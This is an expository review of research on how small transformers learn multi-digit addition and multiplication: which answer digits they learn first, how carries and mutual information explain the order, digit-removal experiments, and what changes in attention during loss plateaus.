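*Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) describes a similar split in a different design, a two-layer network that does not write its answer one token at a time. The first layer is mostly responsible for adding digits in the same position. Such results show that trained networks separate adding from carrying, but only training curves can show whether the parts formed at different times.

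### More practice on hard carries

If carry chains come last because they are rare, training on more of them might help. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) tried this in a later project, *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, which grew to 46 models for addition, subtraction or both. They altered 60% of the training data to include more difficult cases. For addition, they changed some digits in one of the two numbers so that those columns summed to 9.

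Including more hard carry cases made training faster but did not lower the final loss of the one-layer model. Adding a fourth or fifth attention head, or an extra step between the question and the answer, did not lower it either. The smallest change that helped a lot was adding a second layer, with three heads in each layer, as two heads per layer were not enough.

| Model for five-digit addition | Training steps | Final loss | Wrong answers per million |
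| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One layer, three heads | 30,000 | 0.094 | 12,621 |
| Two layers, three heads | 15,000 | 0.000000016 | 0 |

The one-layer model's three heads, each reading one column, can cover a digit's own column and the two below it. That is enough to follow a carry through one column that sums to 9, but not through two. A model with exactly this limit would fail on 1.35% of random questions, close to the measured rate of 1.26%. Because these failures are rare, the earlier one-layer model could reach 99% accuracy without handling long carry chains.

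When Quirke and Barez trained a one-layer model with four heads, two of the heads attended to the same columns. The fourth head therefore did not let the model read an additional column, though it could have in principle.

Given these results, a subtask's loss may stay high either because the model hasn't learned the subtask yet or because it can't learn it with the layers it has. More examples help the model learn the subtask sooner in the first case, but in the second the loss stays high however long training lasts.

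The structure of one two-layer model may reflect the order in which it learned. Before it starts its answer, it computes whether a carry leaves the tens column, taking the units into account. At the hundreds digit, it recomputes that carry from the two tens digits alone, and uses the earlier, more complete result only if the two disagree. Quirke and colleagues think the model first learned the simple rule and later added a correction. This is plausible, but the evidence is the structure of the finished network rather than curves from its training.

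### What "semi-independently" can mean

Quirke and Barez conclude from their curves that the model trains each digit "semi-independently". The evidence supports this well in the sense that no digit seems to need a particular other digit to improve first. The digits improve at different times, and Nanda and Lieberum saw the order change between runs. If the hundreds digit could improve only after the tens, the tens would improve first in every run.

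The curves can't show that learning one digit has no effect on learning the next. Suppose that mastering the leading digit halves the time the model needs to learn the thousands digit. The two losses would still drop separately, and the plot would look much like one for two unrelated digits. Testing for an effect requires changing the training, for example by removing one digit from the loss and checking whether the others still improve. The next section describes an experiment on four-number addition that tests for such dependence.

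There is good reason to expect learning one digit to affect learning the others. The same attention heads and feed-forward network serve every answer position, so an update that helps with one digit changes the parameters used for all of them. In the one-layer model, a single head supplies the plain sum for each digit in turn, moving from one column to the next. Perhaps the model learns how to add two digits only once, but has to learn separately for each position which two digits to attend to. This would produce separate loss drops despite the shared parameters, though neither pair of researchers tested it.

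"Independent" better describes the finished one-layer model, which works out each digit separately from the question and passes nothing on to the next. When Quirke and Barez disabled all the heads at the step that computes the thousands digit, 85 of the 98 wrong answers they list had an error in that digit alone. Disabling the heads at each of the other steps gave similar results for the digit computed at that step.

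The accurate two-layer models share more computation across answer digits. Quirke and colleagues found that components active before the equals sign often help with several of these digits. In one model, disabling one head at the last digit of the question affected the four highest digits of the answer but not the tens or units. A long carry chain can change all of those higher digits, so a model that resolves the chain before producing the answer can use the result for each of them.

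## Four-number addition: digits learned from the highest place down

In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao and colleagues used sums of four numbers to test whether a model needs to learn one digit before it can learn another. Their models learned the thousands digit first and the units digit last. When they kept a model from learning the thousands digit, it didn't learn the other digits either.

A typical problem is 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740. Each number is a random integer from 0 to 999, so the answer has at most four digits. A column of four digits can total 36 before any incoming carry, so a carry can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, not just 0 or 1.

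The model had six layers and about 10.6 million parameters, and it trained on one million sums in batches of 512. A run of 200,000 steps went through the whole set about 100 times, whereas the five-digit experiments used fresh sums throughout. Memorising the training set can't explain the results, because there are a trillion possible questions and error rates on test questions eventually fell to about zero.

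### From the thousands to the units

With plain output, the model learned the digits strictly from left to right. It had learned the tens digit after about 25,000 steps and the units digit after about 40,000.

With reversed output, the model had to write the example's answer as 0471, starting with the units digit. It still learned the thousands digit first and the units digit last. The error rates fell in four sharp drops separated by plateaus, and training took much longer. The learning order also stayed the same when Zhao and colleagues scrambled the output digits in two other ways, and when they reversed the digits of the input numbers.

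This surprised Zhao and colleagues, who had expected reversed output to be easier. Lee and colleagues had found it easier when a model of the same size added two numbers. The two results are compatible because Lee and colleagues counted how many different examples a model needs, while Zhao and colleagues counted how many training steps it needs when it has plenty of examples. Still, reversing the output doesn't make every kind of addition faster to learn.

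Because the units digit comes last, exact match can't rise much above 10% until the model learns it.

Numerical error, the difference between the model's answer and the correct one, shrinks well before that. In a run with reversed output, Zhao and colleagues plotted the errors on a scale of ±800 for steps 1,000 to 1,800, ±100 for steps 8,000 to 12,000, and ±20 for steps 60,000 to 64,000. In each period, the errors were close to normally distributed around zero. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model works like an approximation algorithm that gets steadily more precise.

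The shrinking errors are solid evidence of progress that exact match misses, but the bell shape is weak evidence of how the model adds. A model that knew the thousands digit and guessed the other three at random would also make errors centred on zero, in a triangular distribution between −999 and 999 that is hard to tell from a bell curve.

The finished models also do more than approximate. Zhao and colleagues tested a four-number model on sums in which every column produces the largest possible carry. It got 95.2% of them completely right, slightly below its accuracy of over 97% on ordinary test questions.

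### What one input digit reveals

The thousands digit is learned first, even though it can depend on all twelve input digits and the units digit depends on only four. The hundreds column is usually enough to predict it. For random questions, the calculated accuracy on the thousands digit is 94% for a model that uses only the four hundreds digits and makes the best guess about the incoming carry.

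Zhao and colleagues explain the order with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For two quantities *X* and *Y* it is

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log₂ [ *p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*)) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. Mutual information is zero exactly when *X* and *Y* are independent.

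For example, adding two random digits with no incoming carry produces a carry 45% of the time, so the uncertainty about the carry is 0.993 bits. If one digit is 0, a carry is impossible, and if it is 9, the chance is 90%. Averaged over all values of that digit, the remaining uncertainty is 0.709 bits, so knowing one digit provides about 0.28 bits of information about the carry.

The same digit gives no information about the final digit of the column. If it is 7, the other digit can be anything from 0 to 9, and each one produces a different final digit, so all ten final digits remain equally likely.

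Once the carry is known, an input digit provides an average of 0.42 bits of information about the column's final digit. For example, in a column that receives no carry but produces one, if one input digit is 1, the other must be 9, so the final digit is 0. If one input digit is 2 in such a column, the final digit can only be 0 or 1.

With four numbers, the thousands digit of the answer is the carry out of the hundreds column. If the first number has a 9 in the hundreds place, the sum is 2000 or more about 81% of the time, compared with 19% if it has a 0 there. A model can learn this pattern from a single input digit and then improve its prediction by using the other digits one at a time.

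The units digit of the sum allows no such partial progress. A model that uses only three of the four numbers' units digits can't predict it better than chance, because the fourth can still shift the result to any of the ten values. This is a plausible reason for a long plateau, since training changes a model in small steps, each following whatever lowers the loss a little.

### The theorem and the measured curves

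Zhao and colleagues state this as a theorem. Let *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃ be the hundreds, tens and units digits of one input number, and let *e*₀, *e*₁, *e*₂ and *e*₃ be the digits of the answer from the thousands down. Let *c*ᵢ₋₁ be the carry out of the column that contains *a*ᵢ. If the inputs are uniformly random, then:

- *I*(*a*₁; *e*₀) > 0, so the hundreds digit of an input is informative about the thousands digit of the answer.
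- *I*(*a*ᵢ; *e*ⱼ) = 0 for all *i* and *j* from 1 to 3, so no single input digit is informative about any lower digit of the answer.
- *I*(*a*ᵢ; *e*ᵢ | *c*ᵢ₋₁) > 0 for *i* from 1 to 3, so each input digit becomes informative about the answer digit in its own column once the carry out of that column is known.

To prove the last part, we only need to consider columns that produce no carry. If such a column contains a 9, everything else in it must be 0, so the answer digit is 9. If it contains a 0, the answer digit can be 0. The answer digit therefore depends on the input digit.

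According to Zhao and colleagues, the model uses these signals in turn to learn the digits from highest to lowest. A model that has learned the thousands digit can compute the carry out of the hundreds column, which makes the hundreds digit partly predictable. To get the hundreds digit exactly right, it must also compute the carry out of the tens column, which helps it predict the tens digit.

The carry has to be worked out because the written digits don't reveal it. Zhao and colleagues note that the hundreds digit of the answer depends on both the incoming carry and the random total of its own column. Knowing only that the hundreds digit is 7 therefore doesn't help with the tens digit.

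The theorem doesn't imply that a model must learn in this order. It applies to one input digit at a time, but the four units digits together completely determine the units digit of the answer, so a model that happened to combine all four could learn that digit first.

To compare the theory with training, Zhao and colleagues measured the same quantities in the model's predictions. They grouped test questions by the value of an input digit (and by the carry, for the lower places), averaged the model's probabilities for each answer digit, and calculated how much the averages differed between groups. The measured information started near zero for each digit and rose to the level in the training data just as the loss on that digit dropped.

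This match in timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that predicts a digit perfectly reproduces all of that digit's statistics, including its mutual information with the inputs. The measured information would rise when the loss dropped, whatever the cause, even if the model had learned the school method. Testing for the cause requires changing the training.

### Taking one digit away

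Zhao and colleagues replaced the correct thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit from 0 to 3. They used reversed output, so the random digit came last and the model never saw it while predicting the other three. After 400,000 steps, error rates on most of the lower digits were still around 90%, the rate for random guessing. They then randomised other digits, and in some later runs kept the correct answers but removed one digit from the loss.

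| Output | Digit affected | Change | Effect on the other digits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reversed | Thousands | Random | Lower digits stay near chance |
| Reversed | Hundreds | Random | Tens error stays above 20%, units not learned |
| Reversed | Tens | Random | All learned |
| Reversed | Units | Random | All learned |
| Plain | Thousands | Random | Lower digits stay at chance |
| Plain | Hundreds | Random | Tens and units learned, but about five times more slowly |
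| Reversed | Thousands | No loss | Lower digits stay near chance |
| Reversed | Hundreds | No loss | Tens and units stay near chance, thousands learned only in part |

The runs without a loss on the random digits rule out the possibility that noise from those digits alone prevented the model from learning the lower ones. No model can predict a random digit, so its position keeps producing a large loss, which pushes the parameters shared by all the digits in directions unrelated to addition.

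When the experimenters instead set the loss on the thousands digit to zero, that digit contributed no gradient, and the targets for the other digits were still correct. The three lower digits nevertheless stayed near 90% error for 800,000 steps. Noise therefore isn't necessary for the failure. The model was missing whatever it would have gained from learning the thousands digit.

This is strong evidence that a model adding four numbers does not learn its digits "semi-independently", the term Quirke and Barez used for sums of two numbers.

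The model still learned the units digit in the run with random tens digits, which seems to go against the explanation. But it could also have learned about the carry out of the units column from the hundreds digit. That carry passes through the tens column and changes the hundreds digit in 13.5% of random sums, so a model must account for it to always get the hundreds digit right.

The same calculation fits the other runs with random digits and reversed output. The carry out of the tens column changes the thousands digit in about 15% of sums, so a model trained with random hundreds digits still gets some training signal for computing that carry, and it did partly learn the tens digit. The carry out of the units column changes the thousands digit in only 1.35% of sums, and this model never learned the units digit. With random thousands digits, the model has no higher digit from which to learn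 the carry out of the hundreds column. Zhao and colleagues don't make this calculation, but it supports their account better than the timing of the curves does.

The run without a loss on the hundreds digit fits less well. The model should have learned the thousands digit first, as usual, but its error rate on that digit fluctuated and remained substantial. It also did worse on the tens digit than in the run with random hundreds digits, even though the noise from those random digits was gone. Both differences are unexplained.

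These runs also don't show exactly what the model gains from the thousands digit. It could be the carry, as the mutual information suggests, or something more general, such as learning to attend to the right columns. Training on numbers whose digits aren't uniformly distributed could help separate the two. If small digits were more common, the units digit of one addend would help predict the units digit of the answer, and the model should be able to start with that digit.

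### Larger models, scratchpads and other designs

Zhao and colleagues also trained versions of the small model with 20 million and 100 million parameters, which needed more steps but learned the digits in the same order. They then fine-tuned Pythia-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters that had already been trained on ordinary text. It got none of the sums right before fine-tuning and hadn't reached 100% accuracy after 200,000 steps, but it too learned the higher digits first. When they trained the original model with two more random seeds, the timing of the drops changed slightly but the order stayed the same.

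A scratchpad, which makes the model write out intermediate steps before its answer, had more effect. In one format, the model first grouped the digits by place. For the sum 349 + 102 + 382 + 907, it would write this before the answer:

100(3 + 1 + 3 + 9) + 10(4 + 0 + 8 + 0) + 1(9 + 2 + 2 + 7)

This cut training from about 60,000 steps to 10,000, but the model still learned the digits in the same order. In a longer format, the model also wrote the total of each group, here 100(16) + 10(12) + 1(20), before the answer. Training then took 1,000 steps. The model still learned the thousands digit first, but it learned the other three at nearly the same time.

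Zhao and colleagues tried two common alternative ways of representing token position, rotary embeddings and the relative position biases from Google's T5 model, with reversed output. Both models learned the thousands, hundreds and tens in the usual order but hadn't learned the units digit after more than two million steps. Judged by exact match, these runs would look like near-total failures, even though the models had learned three of the four digits.

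An encoder-only model only partly followed this order. In the standard design, each position can use information only from earlier positions, whereas this model lets every position in the question and partial answer use information from every other, and recomputes them all after each new digit. The thousands and hundreds digits still improved first, and the tens digit began to improve before the units digit, but later in training the error on the units digit fell below the error on the tens.

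### Sums of two numbers

Zhao and colleagues also ran their six-layer model on sums of two numbers, and it again learned from the highest digit down. *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* (2024) had found earlier signs of this. It trained a six-layer model on 100,000 sums of two numbers with reversed output and tracked R², a measure of how well predictions fit the correct values, for each digit. Early in training, R² was higher for the top digits, and the lower digits caught up later.

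The paper attributes this order to the model learning the hardest positions first. Mutual information explains it better, since difficulty by itself wouldn't make a digit quicker to learn. Elsewhere, the paper says the top two positions were learned last. Both can be true if the model quickly gets a rough fit on these digits but takes longest to perfect them. Later in training, R² was indeed lower and less stable for the higher digits than for the lower ones.

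The paper also reports almost no correlation between the R² values of different digits, and concludes that the model can handle them independently. But if learning one digit lets the model learn the next one much later, their curves rise at different times and may show little correlation. The runs with a digit removed are a much better test of independence.

*What Happens During the Loss Plateau* (2025) likewise reports that a model adding two numbers with reversed output solves the leading digit while the overall loss is still flat.

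Two-number addition has at least one clear exception to this order. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* reports that a one-layer model trained on five-digit addition with plain output learned the units digit fastest, and attributes this to the units digit needing no carry. Nanda and Lieberum's one-layer model, by contrast, tended to learn the highest digits first.

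The number of layers and the number of inputs may both matter. A model that adds two numbers can master the units digit by learning the results for 100 pairs of digits, compared with 10,000 combinations for four numbers. It therefore has a much better chance of learning the units digit without help from the higher places.

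## Multiplication: outer digits learned first and middle digits last

Small transformers trained on multiplication usually learn the digits at both ends of the answer first and the middle digits last. Researchers have seen this with one-digit multipliers, with numbers of up to 40 digits, and with products of two four-digit numbers. In some runs the model never learns the middle digits, and exact-match accuracy stays near 1% even though much of the answer is right.

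### Multiplying by a single digit

In *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a one-layer model to multiply a five-digit number by a single digit. One of their examples is 47134 × 9 = 424206.

| Column | Its own product | Carry in | Total | Digit written | Carry out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Units | 4 × 9 = 36 | 0 | 36 | 6 | 3 |
| Tens | 3 × 9 = 27 | 3 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
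| Hundreds | 1 × 9 = 9 | 3 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Thousands | 7 × 9 = 63 | 1 | 64 | 4 | 6 |
| Ten-thousands | 4 × 9 = 36 | 6 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| Hundred-thousands | none | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The steps resemble those of addition, but a carry can be anything from 0 to 8.

The loss on the units digit and the leading digit fell much sooner, and with less noise, than the loss on the four digits between them. The loss curves for those four digits look alike. Qiu and colleagues attribute the difference to the steps each digit requires. The units digit needs no carry, and the leading digit is only a carry. Each middle digit needs its own product and an incoming carry, and its column may also produce a carry for the next one.

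Qiu and colleagues also sorted the training cases by subtask, as Quirke and Barez had done for addition. The losses fell in this order:

1. Products that produce no carry, such as 2 × 3 = 6.
2. Products that produce a carry, together with the carry itself. In 7 × 8 = 56, for instance, the model has to write 6 and carry 5.
3. Using a carry from the neighbouring column. This loss stayed on a plateau at first.
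4. Using a carry and also passing one on. This loss fell last and was by far the noisiest.

According to Qiu and colleagues, the model must get simple products right before it can do anything else, and it can't use carries until it can calculate them. This explanation fits the order of learning, but the first step also has a simpler one. Of the 100 pairs of digits, 42 have a product below 10, and 36 of those include a 0 or a 1. The model can get those 36 right by writing 0 or copying the other digit, without knowing any multiplication table.

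The second group's two losses fall together, which makes sense because a model that has learned 7 × 8 = 56 has both the digit (6) and the carry (5).

The last group is more surprising. In the addition experiment, the hardest carry cases were also the rarest, at 6% of the data. Here, Qiu and colleagues define the group as every column that both receives and produces a carry. For random questions, that includes 46% of cases in the tens column, so rarity can't explain why the model learns this subtask last. The number of steps the subtask takes is a better explanation.

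Carries from further down also matter more in multiplication than in addition. The table shows how accurately a model would predict the hundreds digit if it applied each rule perfectly to random digits.

| Rule | Adding two numbers | Multiplying by one digit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore carries | 50.5% | 38.6% |
| Use the carry that the tens column produces by itself | 95.5% | 87.2% |
| Also take account of the carry from the units | 100% | 100% |

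The multiplier strongly affects the last step. If it is 2 or 5, an incoming carry never changes the outgoing one, whereas if it is 9, the carry from the units changes the carry out of the tens in 36% of cases. This may be why the last curve is so noisy, because all columns of a question share one multiplier and each batch contains a different mix of multipliers. Qiu and colleagues do report low loss in this group for easy multipliers and high loss for others, although their examples of easy ones, 0 and 1, never produce a carry.

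A 2026 follow-up, *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, repeated the experiment with 5,000 training steps instead of 2,000. The model again learned the units and leading digits first, and it learned the subtasks in the same order. The loss on plain products now had a second clear drop, which the paper attributes to the model first learning products without a carry and later adapting to carries.

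The follow-up also disabled the attention heads of a trained three-head model one at a time. A different head was essential to each of three subtasks: plain products, carries, and using a carry while passing one on. Disabling that head raised the subtask's loss from almost zero to between 5.6 and 7.8, while disabling either of the others never raised it above 1.3. Models trained with other random seeds or optimisers behaved similarly.

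Division by a single digit gave a related pattern in the same paper. The model learned the leading digit of the quotient first, since it needs no remainder from an earlier step, and then the following digits in order, except that it learned the units digit before its neighbours. If the division is exact, the last digit of the dividend limits what the units digit of the quotient can be. For example, when a number ending in 4 is divisible by 6, the quotient must end in 4 or 9.

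### Long numbers and the two ends of a product

Zhao and colleagues used their six-layer model to multiply numbers of up to 40 digits by a single digit. The same design had learned sums strictly from the highest digit down. With products, it learned the units digit early and worked upwards, while also working downwards from the highest digit. This happened with plain and reversed output, with two scrambled orders of the answer digits, and also with numbers of up to 50 digits.

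Progress from the highest digits is harder to interpret than progress from the lowest. Zhao and colleagues chose the length of each long number at random, from 1 to 40 digits, and their scoring pads short answers with zeros. If the test numbers vary in the same way, the 41st position is zero in more than 97% of answers, and the 21st in about half. A model that had learned only how long the answer should be would already have low error rates in the highest positions.

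The early learning of the units digit has no such complication, and it is the clearest difference from addition. In a sum, one input digit gives no information about the units digit of the answer. In a product it often does:

- If one factor ends in 0, the product ends in 0.
- If one factor ends in 5, the product ends in 0 or 5.
- If one factor ends in 2, 4, 6 or 8, the product ends in an even digit.
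- If one factor ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, all ten endings remain equally likely.

When the factors' digits are random, the uncertainty about the units digit of their product is 3.03 bits. Knowing the last digit of one factor removes 0.68 bits, or 22%. The model can therefore lower its loss a little by using the last digit of one factor, and then lower it further by combining the last digits of both.

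Accuracy would not show this first improvement. A model that uses neither digit does best by always answering 0, which is right 27% of the time. Using one of the two digits can lower the loss from 2.10 to 1.63, but it can't raise accuracy above 27%, because 0 is still at least as likely as any other answer. If the digit it uses is 1, 3, 7 or 9, all ten answers are equally likely.

Carries weaken this signal in the higher columns. For any multiplier from 1 to 9, a digit well inside a long product takes each of the ten values about equally often. Knowing the multiplier alone therefore helps predict such a digit only when the multiplier is 0.

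*Faith and Fate* (2023) had already used a similar measure of information to predict which digits of a product a language model would get right without doing the whole calculation. It found that the first one or two digits of a product correlate strongly with the first one or two digits of each factor, and that the last one or two digits of the product depend only on the last one or two digits of each factor. The models it tested did learn these shortcuts.

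For example, 2345 × 6789 = 15920205. The first two digits of each factor place the product between 2300 × 6700 = 15410000 and 2400 × 6800 = 16320000, so its first digit is 1 and its second is 5 or 6. The last two digits of each factor give 45 × 89 = 4005, so the product ends in 05. Neither shortcut determines the four middle digits.

Zhao and colleagues also tracked mutual information during training on multiplication. It reached the training data's level early for digits near both ends of the product. As with addition, this match in timing doesn't show what caused the order. They report removing digits from training only for sums, so it is unclear whether a model must learn a product's outer digits before its inner ones.

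### Counting the digit pairs in each column

When both factors have several digits, each column also requires adding several products. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, studied this with products of two four-digit numbers. Their model had six layers and 4.8 million parameters, excluding token embeddings. It trained on a million examples, chosen to include plenty of questions with few carries and plenty with many. It wrote the leading digit first.

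Number the digits of the two factors *a* and *b* from 0 at the units. The digit in column *c* of the answer is then

*d*_c = (*S*_c + *γ*_c) mod 10,

where *S*_c is the sum of all products *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ with *i* + *j* = *c*, and *γ*_c is the incoming carry. "Mod 10" means keeping only the last digit. The carry to the next column is the total *S*_c + *γ*_c divided by 10 and rounded down.

The tens column, for instance, contains two products, *a*₀*b*₁ and *a*₁*b*₀. The table lists the number of these products in each column, the largest possible incoming carry (calculated from 9999 × 9999), and the order in which the model learned the digits.

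| Answer digit | Digit pairs | Largest carry in | Learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Units | 1 | 0 | First |
| Tens | 2 | 8 | Second |
| Hundreds | 3 | 17 | Third |
| Thousands | 4 | 26 | Last |
| Ten-thousands | 3 | 35 | Last |
| Hundred-thousands | 2 | 27 | Third |
| Millions | 1 | 18 | Second |
| Ten-millions | 0 | 9 | First |

In Satariyan and colleagues' equation, the leading digit is just the carry out of the millions column, since all sixteen digit products belong to lower columns. They write at one point that the leading digit depends on one pair of digits, like the units digit, but this contradicts the equation.

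The number of pairs in each column fits the learning order well. The model never learned a digit later than one whose column has more pairs. When two columns have the same number of pairs, the model first learned the lower one, which always has the smaller incoming carry. For example, the units and millions columns each have one pair, but the carry into the millions column can be as large as 18.

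Extra pairs make a column harder to learn because its digit depends on all of them. If a model gets the incoming carry and three of the four products in the thousands column right but omits the fourth, its digit is correct only if the missing product ends in 0, which happens 27% of the time with random digits. The units digit of a four-number sum was similarly difficult in the addition experiments.

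Qiu and colleagues tested the overlap between products more directly by multiplying five-digit numbers by five-digit multipliers in which some digits were always zero. With a multiplier such as 30007, the two partial products overlap only in the ten-thousands and hundred-thousands columns. Their one-layer model with plain output got those digits right 29% and 40% of the time, and every other digit right at least 85% of the time. When the multiplier's two nonzero digits were adjacent, as in 00037, the products overlapped in more columns and the errors spread to more digits.

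With no digits fixed at zero, the same kind of model had the following accuracies, from the leading digit to the units:

91%, 40%, 13%, 11%, 10%, 10%, 11%, 12%, 33%, 100%.

Exact match was 0%. *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024) describes the same U shape in products of three- to five-digit numbers, with accuracy above 95% at the ends and about 10% in the middle. It reports accuracy at the end of training rather than learning curves, but the digits with the lowest accuracy are the ones Satariyan and colleagues' model learned last.

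### An exact match of 1%

Satariyan and colleagues trained their model with and without a space token between digits. The three runs with spaces, which used different random seeds, reached 89%, 80% and 78% exact match. The single run without spaces reached 1%.

The curves for individual digits show that only the middle digits failed to converge in the run without spaces, even after 200,000 steps.

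A model that always got six of the eight digits right and guessed the other two at random would also score 1%, with a mean digit accuracy of 77.5%. This example may not match the actual run, because Satariyan and colleagues don't report an accuracy for each digit. A model with five perfect digits and three at about 22% accuracy would also score about 1%.

Their curves plot something other than accuracy. For each position they show the log error,

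log(|predicted digit − correct digit| + 1),

which is zero for a correct digit and grows with the size of the mistake. With natural logarithms, guessing every digit at random gives an average of about 1.28. A model that was always off by one would score 0.69, which looks like substantial progress, although its accuracy would be zero. This matters here because nearly all the errors left at the end of the successful runs were off by one, mostly in the thousands and ten-thousands digits. A falling curve can therefore mean either that the model gets more digits right or that its wrong digits get closer.

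The plotted curves for the format with spaces are also averages over the three seeds. Satariyan and colleagues report that each run learned the digits in the same order, but the averages are of little use for judging how abruptly a single run learned each digit.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, found much the same failure in an independent experiment, which makes the single run without spaces more convincing. They trained a two-layer model to multiply two four-digit numbers, with the digits of the factors and the answer reversed. The loss on the units, tens and leading digits fell almost at once, and the loss on the hundreds digit fell later. The model never learned the other four digits. A 12-layer model showed the same pattern.

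Bai and colleagues plot the actual loss for each digit, so their curves avoid the ambiguity of log error. Exact match was about 1%. Digit accuracy levelled off at about 81% and stayed there when they extended training from 13 to 60 passes through the data.

The 81% digit accuracy is higher than the 55% expected if the model had learned four digits and guessed the other four at chance. The model must therefore have partly learned some of the middle digits, unless the score also counts easy tokens outside the number. But if errors were independent and every digit was at least 10% accurate, a mean of 81% would imply an exact match of at least 3.8%, which is higher than the reported figure. Perhaps the errors tended to fall on different questions, so that nearly every answer had at least one.

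Models can also get past this point without spaces between the digits. Qiu and colleagues reached 99.9% on products of two five-digit numbers with more layers, reversed output, and more questions in which the multiplier had only one nonzero digit. Their one-layer setup without these changes had scored 0%. Satariyan and colleagues suggest that each space gives the model a separate place to prepare the next digit, but they haven't tested this against other explanations, such as the extra computation that more tokens allow.

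Bai and colleagues kept the two-layer design and the reversed format but also trained the model to predict, at each answer position, the column's total including the incoming carry (*S*_c + *γ*_c in the equation above). With this extra target, the model reached 99% exact match. It again learned the units, tens and leading digits first, then the digits further in, and the hundred-thousands digit last.

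The extra target didn't add any layers or attention heads to the network that computes the answer, so two layers were enough to represent a solution. The original model's middle digits stayed at a high loss because training failed to find one, even though those digits were the only remaining source of loss and produced gradients throughout the plateau.

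## What changes inside the model while the loss is flat

A flat stretch in a digit's loss curve means the model has stopped getting better at predicting that digit. Its parameters still change at every training step, and the later drop may depend on some of those changes. Nanda and Lieberum assumed this when they attributed their digit curves to circuits whose parts grow together, but they didn't measure the parts during a plateau. Later experiments did, starting with tasks even simpler than column addition.

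### Sums of neighbouring numbers

In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau*, Gopalani and Hu gave a transformer 16 random numbers from 1 to 16. It had to copy the first number and then output the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17, which is the remainder after dividing by 17:

*y*₁ = *x*₁, and *y*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ₋₁ + *x*ᵢ) mod 17 for *i* from 2 to 16.

If the numbers begin 5, 14, 9, the answer begins 5, 2, 6. There are no carries, so the model only has to find the right two inputs for each output and learn to add them.

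Gopalani and Hu trained a model with one layer and one attention head, using fresh examples at every step. They left out softmax, which normally turns attention scores into positive weights that add up to 1, because earlier work had suggested that it contributes to sudden learning. The plateau appeared anyway, and it was longer when they put softmax back.

The model soon learned to copy the first number. The loss then hardly changed for a while before it fell quickly, and accuracy on the other output positions rose just as fast. Accuracy here is the average over all 16 output positions, so the sudden rise does not come from exact-match scoring.

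The other positions are hard to learn step by step because using half of the relevant information barely lowers the loss. A model that ignores the input has a loss of 2.83 on each of these positions. A model that uses one of the two correct inputs can rule out only one of the 17 possible answers, which lowers its loss by just 2%, to 2.77.

To see whether the model was making progress anyway, Gopalani and Hu measured where its head attended. Let *A*ᵢⱼ be the attention score that output position *i* gives to position *j*, and let Ω be the set of pairs in which output *i* really depends on input *j*. Their attention progress measure is

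APM = Σ₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎∈Ω |*A*ᵢⱼ| / Σ₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎ |*A*ᵢⱼ|,

the share of all attention that goes to the correct inputs. The formula uses absolute values because scores can be negative without softmax. A head that spread its attention evenly would score below 0.1.

Attention progress rose from near 0 to near 0.8 over the run, more gradually than the loss fell. Between steps 50 and 150, attention progress increased noticeably while the loss barely decreased.

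The model's outputs also changed during the plateau. Within about 50 steps, it had begun to repeat itself, and about 80% of its output tokens matched the next token, compared with about 6% in correct answers. The internal states at different output positions, excluding the first, had become nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95. This similarity arose after the attention layer, so the head was apparently passing almost the same information to every position. Both the repetition rate and the cosine similarity started to fall before the loss did.

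Gopalani and Hu also found parallel states early in the training of language models. In four Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, average similarity rose from 0.4–0.65 to above 0.9 within a few steps. In OLMo-2 7B, another open model, it fell from 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. Parallel states therefore aren't limited to small models, but these measurements don't show whether better attention ends them in large ones.

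### Changing the attention by hand

Attention progress could rise before the loss falls without having anything to do with the drop. Gopalani and Hu therefore intervened in training.

| Change | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| Multiply attention to the correct inputs by 10 from the start | Faster learning; similarity peaks at about 0.6, and only briefly |
| Multiply it by 0.2 or 0.5 from the start | Much longer plateau with repeated outputs |
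| Start with the finished embeddings and attention weights, and keep them fixed | Much faster learning without a significant plateau |
| Start with the finished feed-forward network, and keep it fixed | Plateau remains |

The first result isn't surprising by itself, because multiplying those scores directs the model to the inputs that matter. Comparing the last two rows is more informative. In both, the model starts with part of the finished solution, but only the attention part removes the plateau. The model therefore seems to spend most of the plateau finding the right inputs and little time learning to add them.

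Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tried a similar intervention with ordinary softmax attention. Their model read 16 random bits and had to output 16 more. Each output bit was the parity of three particular input bits: 1 if an odd number of them were 1, and 0 otherwise. The total loss had long plateaus and sharp drops, and the model learned a single output bit in each drop. When the researchers raised the attention scores of the correct input bits, the model learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once.

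In the second task, each output depended on three neighbouring cells in an earlier row. Longer rows produced longer plateaus, and with 512 cells the model made no progress in 10,000 steps. With the same intervention, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps regardless of row length. The rule for computing the output was the same at every length, so the extra time must have gone into finding the right cells.

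### The leading digit during the plateau

Gopalani and Hu's addition model got the leading digit of the sum right while the overall loss was still flat. The model added two numbers of up to four digits and wrote the sum in reverse, so the leading digit came last.

The reversed format makes the leading digit easy to predict. By the time the model reaches it, the thousands digit of the answer is already in the sequence. That digit and the two input digits in the same column determine the carry that becomes the leading digit, so the model can predict it from those three tokens without working out any of the lower carries.

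With random digits, getting this digit right removes only 7% of the loss on the answer. It removes less than 3% of the training loss, because that also includes the digits of the question, which no model can predict.

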